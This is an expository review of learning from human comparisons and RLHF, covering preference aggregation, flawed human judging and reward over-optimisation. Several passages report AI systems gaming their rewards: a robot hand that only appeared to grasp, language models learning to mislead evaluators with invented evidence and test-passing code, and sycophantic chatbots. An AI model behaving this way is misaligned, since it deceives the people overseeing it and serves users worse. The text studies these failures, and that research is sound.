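| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the reference model hardly ever gives C, so the policy can realistically choose only between A and B. B beats C 3.6 per cent of the time, because of the small minority, and A beats C 3.2 per cent of the time. B therefore gets the higher score and the policy learns to give B, although A is more than six times better on average and would win 71 per cent of direct comparisons with B.

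The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. Developers typically sample the compared answers from that model, which should reduce the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two sets of answers have identical distributions. If the researcher samples the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see a risk of this on Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often and combines all votes in one Bradley-Terry fit.

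### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have a single model produce a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons from Anthropic. Judges had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model had no information about which criterion the judge had used.

They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time. When a model produced a distribution of scores for each answer and the researchers used the average, the figure rose to 31 or 32 per cent, depending on the type of distribution. When they used the score that an answer had only a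 1 per cent chance of falling below, the figures fell to 20 and 13 per cent.

These cautious versions were only slightly worse at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts, doing so 66 per cent of the time compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. But the researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. Caution also penalises any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs. In another example from the same paper, most users of a college admissions chatbot don't want to read about grants for low-income students, while a few depend on that information. A cautious score, taken from the low end of the distribution, would reflect the majority's irritation.

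Training a separate model for each group can serve such minorities. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of the language model, one for each group. They estimate how likely each judge is to belong to each group, train each group's copy with more weight on comparisons from its likely members, and repeat. The developer has to choose the number of groups, record which comparisons came from the same person, and train a full language model for each group. Shirali and colleagues warn that fitting a reward model for each individual requires significant additional training and storage.

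The developer must also decide what to show a new user whose group is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that minimises the largest *regret*, where a group's regret is the amount it loses compared with its own best policy. In the example with 60 and 40 people, ignoring the KL penalty, this policy would choose B 91 per cent of the time and leave each group with a regret of 0.91 units. Because a regret is a difference between scores, the arbitrary zero of each group's scores cancels. The unit does not cancel, so the regrets of a group that answers more consistently count for more.

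Longer rankings make groups easier to find but take judges more time. Li and colleagues avoid some of this work by having a language model write extra answers and assuming that all of them rank below the ones people judged. A fitted ranking model gave lower scores to over 81 per cent of the extra answers, so the assumption was wrong for up to 19 per cent of them. Computing scores for every answer under every group's model also takes a lot of computation, although an approximation cut running time and memory by up to a factor of three. On two datasets, the method improved ranking accuracy by 15.2 per cent on average. The baselines included both a single ranking model and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, so this average does not measure how much developers would gain by giving up a single score.

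*Nash learning from human feedback* does not use a score. Raheja and Pochhi define its aim as a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer people prefer. In the cycle with three groups, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C. A policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the solution.

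Nash learning also avoids the exponential losses of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, whatever the reference model, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. But D is still 2.53 when β is 5, and Nash learning does not help the 40 people with 10 units at stake. If everybody answers without error, A beats B and the policy always gives A. Developers also lose the convenience of a score, because they need a model that predicts the result for any two answers and can judge an answer only by choosing something to compare it with.

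### The case for a single score

A developer who keeps a single score can point out that the worst cases are carefully constructed and that most remedies need information she doesn't have. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everybody may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Measurements of disagreement give this defence partial support. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about three quarters of comparisons, but agreement rates don't show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences and how much from carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores is explained by the answers themselves rather than by hidden context. In one version of their model, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness comparisons and 77 per cent for the harmlessness ones, but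 only 53 per cent when the two sets were combined. A second version gave 63, 53 and 41 per cent. These percentages depend too much on the model to establish how good a single score is, but in both versions a single score fits worse when the data combine helpfulness and harmlessness.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates chatbot answers on several criteria. The answers ranked highest and lowest for truthfulness had nearly the same helpfulness scores, so a score for one would not predict the other well. Developers can avoid this hidden context with little extra work by recording which question each judge answered and fitting a separate score for each question.

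How often cycles occur is harder to establish, because most data for training chatbots cannot reveal them. A cycle requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with every pair compared. In many datasets, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, and rankings like those for InstructGPT cannot record a cycle. Comparisons of whole language models are more suitable, because the same pairs are compared many times. Fang and colleagues cite recent statistical tests of whether such data are consistent with any model based on score differences.

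## When people's comparisons miss the quantity

Comparisons can pass every test of fit and still measure the wrong quantity. Suppose players always choose the game with the better last ten seconds. Their choices contain no cycles, the players agree with each other, and a Bradley-Terry model predicts new comparisons accurately. The model's scores then rank the games by their endings, and a designer who reads them as enjoyment of the whole game will be wrong. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix the error. She needs to measure enjoyment of the whole game in some other way as well.

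### Remembered and lived experience

A player who compares two finished games is comparing memories of them. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether such comparisons match what people felt at the time. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the researchers warmed the water to about 15 degrees. The students reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the reading was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra 30 seconds, which were still painful, it fell to about 5.7.

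The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Anybody trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short trial, but 22 of the 32 students chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 people in a replication without the dial. The combined count was 46 to 23, and a majority this large would occur about once in 250 tries if people chose at random. A Bradley-Terry model would score the long trial 0.69 higher, and a program using that score to reduce pain would add the extra half-minute.

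On average, the students said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, so they had not decided to put up with more pain for the sake of something else. Six of them thought the long trial had been the shorter of the two, and nine noticed no difference in length. Even those who remembered the durations correctly made little use of them. Choices correlated 0.80 with remembered discomfort and only 0.16 with remembered duration.

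Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by a *peak-and-end* pattern, in which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that somebody had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has the higher total (19 against 15), but its worst and last ratings average 6 instead of 8.

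A study of colonoscopy patients makes it less likely that the students simply remembered the end best because it was the most recent part. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, and their length had no significant effect on how patients judged them, either straight afterwards or a month later, when the last minute was hardly fresher in memory than the first. The cold-water result depends on a noticeable improvement at the end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues also accept that duration may matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect.

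Another explanation, that people sensibly want the better memory, is harder to rule out. The researchers reject it because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would choose to stay in the slowly warming water. Their doubt seems right, but they did not test it.

If the same pattern holds for games, the children's verdicts on Bug-Smasher mostly reflected its best or worst moment and its ending. Yannakakis and Hallam had assumed that the verdicts applied equally to every part of the game. A designer can check by having some players report their feelings during play and seeing whether players also prefer the game with the better reports.

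### A different question from the one modelled

A judge may see and remember everything and still answer a question that the choice model does not describe. When Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards to short clips of robots and games, they assumed that people prefer the clip whose steps add up to more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how well the system acted in the situation it was in. They measure this by *regret*, the amount of reward that the behaviour in the clip gave away:

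regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

In a hypothetical maze, the player loses 1 point for every step until reaching the goal. Two clips each show two steps, and both start six steps from the goal.

| | Walking towards the goal | Walking away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the start | −6 | −6 |
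| Best total from the end | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The two clips have equal sums of reward, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If people choose by regret, with the same logistic formula, 98 per cent will prefer the clip that approaches the goal. The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and his co-authors imagine one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so the first has the higher sum of reward.

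To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van lost points for each move, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After playing the game, the workers compared pairs of short clips, and the researchers kept 1,812 answers from the 50 people who had understood the rules. The average loss per answer, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The summed-reward model assigned an average probability of about 54 per cent to the answers people chose, and the regret model about 57 per cent, so both left most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

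A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, so they were considering something the sum leaves out. When the researchers trained policies on small portions of the data, the regret model led to near-perfect deliveries more often. With several hundred comparisons or more, both models led to near-perfect deliveries every time.

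Summed reward has another weakness in tasks that end when the system succeeds. Adding 2 points to every step of the maze changes no prediction about clips of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. But each step now adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, so the best policy is to never reach the goal. The regret model avoids this problem because a change in the best behaviour also changes which clips it predicts people will prefer.

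*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits a reward function as if they judged by summed reward. In the maze, a step towards the goal would get a fitted value of 0 and a step away −2. A policy that maximised the total would still walk to the goal, so the mistake can be harmless. But if the fit happened to add 2 to every step, the policy could get a higher total by pacing back and forth than by walking to the goal.

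The regret model only works if judges can recognise good behaviour, which is difficult in a game they play badly, and if they prefer a good decision to a lucky result. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket and wins, for example, has made a poor decision with an excellent outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. Christiano's contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", which sounds like a question about outcomes. A developer can therefore reword the question to fit the model, or change the model to fit how people judge.

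### What the judge cannot see

In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges accurately reported what was on the screen, but from their single viewpoint, a hand in front of a ball looked the same as a hand around it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

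People can also misjudge text, because checking a claim takes longer than reading it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers asked people to judge whether individual outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

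| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Reading, reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

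Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed the full set. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing a few more tests. With one of the reading models, they were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

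*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the code behind these results and attributes much of the effect to major bugs. In the reading task, the policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training, and the reward model received none of it. The policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information to judge the answer, so training could only improve the policy's arguments for its guesses. When Chandna and colleagues corrected this for the Chatbot Arena version, correct answers increased along with the reward. But they also switched to a newer model, and they did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two cases.

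The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the observation that people with the passage in front of them approved wrong answers far more often when the argument was polished. A reward model that cannot see the source is also less artificial than it sounds. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which nobody can read in three minutes, so a hurried human judge may be in much the same position. The study bears on comparisons only indirectly, because only one of the three rewards came from pairwise comparisons and the evaluators judged one output at a time.

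### What judges like

Judges can also prefer an answer for a feature that they notice but that doesn't help them. Length is the simplest example. The labellers' preference for longer Reddit summaries was partly justified, but such a preference becomes a bias when the extra words add nothing. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality, and other studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were wordy or assertive.

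A researcher can add a term for answer length to the score formula, fit its weight, and leave the term out when using the score. This works if length has no value of its own. If longer answers are more complete, the correction also removes credit for that completeness, and the researcher cannot tell from the comparisons how much of the weight reflects it.

Flattery, usually called *sycophancy*, raises the same problem in a more awkward form, because a truthful answer will often agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and reports tests of five chatbots, all long since superseded. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer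 while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

To find out whether human comparisons encouraged this, Sharma and his co-authors used 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted the preferred answer in 71.3 per cent of new pairs, nearly as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

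Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. People also tended to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild and one of many. Sharma and colleagues also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it, although both usually preferred the truth.

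Their analysis did not separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Its judgements of whether an answer had agreed inappropriately matched the majority view of three human labellers in 92 per cent of 299 test cases. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

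| Comparisons | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

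When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Only Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. They vote on their own conversations, while the judges for Community Alignment came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values. The three datasets also contain different conversations, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the judges.

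Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe similar findings by Cheng and colleagues, who compared chosen and rejected answers in four datasets. The chosen answers were significantly more flattering, but the differences were small. A slight preference can still have a large effect if training optimizes strongly for the score. The prompt can also increase flattery without any further training. In tests of 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

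In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had become too agreeable. This is the best-known case of a flattering chatbot. The company blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which rate single answers rather than compare pairs. The case is good evidence that what users approve of can differ from what serves them. We can learn little from it about whether comparisons with a franker answer would have prevented the problem, but the small gaps above suggest that they would have helped only somewhat.

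### Better conditions for judging

Most proposed remedies give judges more skill, time or information. Skill alone seems to help only a limited amount. The evaluators Wen and colleagues recruited were experienced readers and programmers, yet they misjudged between 31 and 43 per cent of outputs even before the models had any reward training. Time is more promising, because in the reading task the answers that counted as correct came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But reading a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes, so 10,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours.

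Tools help if they reveal what the judge was missing, as the white lines did for the robot hand. The programmers could run the code, but they tended to try simple inputs, which the trained programs handled. A better tool would have suggested inputs they did not think of. Language models can do this, and can also criticise an answer, break a task into smaller parts or argue the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones judges need help with.

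An AI judge's verdict may also be right for bad reasons. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the judge noticed what mattered. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasons of several AI judges with people's reasons for the same pairs. Typically, between 20 and 30 per cent of correct verdicts rested on flawed reasons, and for one small model 44 per cent did. Some judges missed the main fault in the worse answer and objected to a trivial one. Correct verdicts rarely rested on flawed reasons in mathematics, where faulty reasoning is unlikely to produce the right number.

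Wang and colleagues therefore trained AI judges with an additional reward when a correct verdict came with reasons similar to a person's. These judges became more accurate than judges trained on verdicts alone. A language model estimated how similar the reasons were, and its estimates were checked against only 49 hand-labelled cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Reasons are useful with human judges too. A designer who asks players why they chose a game may learn that they are all describing the last ten seconds of play.

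Written criteria tell judges what to look for and what to ignore, but they can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small chatbot to score well on them. Chatbots trained on criteria that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained on criteria that played it down. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, which is a reason to test criteria before using them rather than avoid them altogether.

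Developers can also wait for later outcomes, such as whether a program still works after a month or whether a player comes back to a game. These outcomes do not depend on how convincing the program or game looked at first. But they arrive late, have many causes, and are only correlates of the quantity, so somebody still has to check how well they track it. For example, a player may return out of habit to a game she no longer enjoys.

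### Preferences and welfare

All these remedies aim to make comparisons a better guide to what people would prefer on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that preferences are not the same as values or welfare. A smoker may accurately report that she prefers a cigarette now, even though she values giving up and is worse off for smoking. On this view, a reward model could predict every choice people make and still be the wrong thing to maximise.

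The cold-water study raises a problem for anyone who wants to replace preferences with something better. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure by adding a milder final stretch, if the only benefit is a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance. Yet the results imply that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one, and experience normally makes a choice better informed. The researchers think there may be no simple answer to which preference should count.

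A defender of comparisons can reply that every available standard depends on human judges. In each of these studies, the judgements that missed the quantity were compared with other human judgements. The dial readings in the cold-water study were also the students' own reports. The correct answers in the reading task were the verdicts of people who had more time, and the automatic grader used to measure flattery was checked against human labels.

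Some judgements are still better than others. Somebody who has read the whole passage can judge it better than somebody who has skimmed it, and the students who remembered the longer trial as less painful were mistaken about their own reports. When a researcher has a reason like these to trust one judgement over another, she doesn't need a theory of welfare. Otherwise, she has to decide which quantity she wants to measure. A hospital that wants patients to return for their next examination has reason to care how they remember the last one, while a nurse deciding whether to give more pain relief should go by what the patient feels now.

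## What happens when the score is maximised

A reward model can predict most human choices correctly and still be a poor thing to maximise. Researchers usually test it on ordinary answers like those people compared, but a policy trained on the score learns to give answers with unusually high scores. Some score highly because they are good, and others because the model overrates them. *Over-optimisation* means raising a score so far that the target quantity stops rising or starts to fall. Even after three small adjustments, the Bug-Smasher controller raised its own score much more clearly than it raised children's reported fun.

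### Picking the best of n

The simplest way to maximise a score is *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program shows the user the one with the highest score.

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This score puts 75 per cent of random pairs in the right order, which is close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a score of 3.55 but a true quality of only 1.77. The other half of its score is error, because answers with large positive errors are more likely to score highest.

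*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, with independent normal errors, the share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the errors in the example had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winner's score would reflect quality. Each extra candidate would still raise the winner's true quality, so ordinary noise makes the score overstate quality but doesn't make it harmful to maximise.

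Maximising the score can be harmful if the score contains a rare, large error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a needless apology, has a true quality of −2 and gets a score of 10. The table shows the averages for the highest-scoring answer with and without this error.

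| Candidates | Score, noise only | True quality, noise only | Score, with the fault | True quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

An accuracy test would hardly detect the fault, since only 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such an apology. But the chance that an apology gets the highest score rises from 1 per cent with 10 candidates to 63 per cent with 1,000, at which point the average top-scoring answer is worse than one picked at random.

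Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original model gives. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can make a rare kind of answer common and then move on to answers that the original model would practically never have given. Gao and colleagues give length as a possible example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit, and the policy would then eventually write answers far longer than any that people judged.

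### Measuring the peak

Finding when over-optimisation begins requires knowing the true quality of answers at many stages of optimisation. Human judgements would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights, and treated its score, the *gold score*, as the truth. When comparing two answers, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as better.

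This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing. They fitted smaller reward models, called *proxies*, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then maximised each proxy's score by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

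Two formulas fitted the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n formula for the gain in gold score, R, becomes R = d(1 − 0.2d). The gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

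For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain in this example peaks at about 1,400 candidates. It would not return to zero until about 200 billion, far more than anyone would generate for one prompt. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, its gain peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

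The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

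Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and over-optimised less. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times brought no improvement. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

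Gao and colleagues connect the results to *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute the shortfall that appears from the start to noise, and most of the later fall to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted to. Independent normal errors alone cannot make the gold score fall, which is consistent with this explanation, but it remains an interpretation because they did not test the causes separately.

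The simulated judge leaves out people's mistakes. A person may choose an answer because it is long, flattering or only seems correct, and the proxy will then learn an error that no gold score reveals. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also warn that the two kinds of reward model may have correlated errors. Both come from the GPT-3 family, so the proxy may share faults with its judge that a person would notice. For both reasons, over-optimisation could begin earlier with human judges than the curves suggest.

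DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and related methods. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

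### More data, larger judges and reasoning

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that the achievable gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula contains the smaller of two limits. If K is smaller, the policy cannot move far enough to use what the comparisons reveal. If the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons cannot identify better answers, and moving further brings only a risk of over-optimisation.

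The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. The peak rises slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test could not distinguish them. The square root fitted better with the larger proxies. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may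 therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they did not test what happens when training produces new ones.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only the answer. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs.

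Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a version of Bradley-Terry scores on which a 400-point lead usually means odds of 10 to 1. This corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. In another test, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

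This is a strong warning against choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test, but weak evidence against having judges reason. The two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen family, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. A different Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. Stories could also get high gold scores despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories at the answer-only peak had the same opening line.

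Larger judges helped more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced peaks of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 points. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, although the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. In contrast to Gao and colleagues' result, the policy's size affected when the score peaked. Under the same reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 320 training steps and an 8-billion-parameter policy after about 130.

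### Staying close and stopping early

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

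A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, the weakest setting they tried gave the highest peak gold score, at 1,122 points, compared with about 378 for the strongest.

A more serious failure can occur when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then obtain an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, while being no more useful.

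Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a score of at least 10,000 once in 100 million tries. A new policy gives such answers once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01. If scores of a million occur once in a trillion tries, a policy that produces them once in 100,000 tries gains the same 10 points with a divergence of less than 0.0002. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.01 could add at most 0.14 to the average.

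If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves the policy without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The best result they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

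This is reassuring about the extreme case for those two models, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the favourable theorem may not apply. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but not every failure. The apology in the earlier example never scored more than 10 and still ruined the choice of the best of 1,000 answers. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may not find them.

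Early stopping works if somebody knows when quality has peaked. The reward model's score cannot show this because it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues could check the gold score, but a developer has to pay for new human judgements or use another model. A second model fitted to the same comparisons may miss the decline. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that an independent language model detected more over-optimisation than a larger reward model trained on the same data.

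### Several reward models at once

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. If five models make independent errors, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a fifth. In the example with noise only, the true quality of the highest-scoring of 100 answers would rise from 1.77 to 2.29, the same as with one model and 1,000 answers.

Real reward models come closer to independence if they start from different language models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random starting values, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

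In best-of-n tests on summaries, the larger evaluator preferred the summary selected with a single reward model to one from the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of reward models built from the same language model, and to 90 per cent for an ensemble built from different ones. The second kind of ensemble requires developers to train several language models from scratch, which is very expensive at the size of a modern chatbot.

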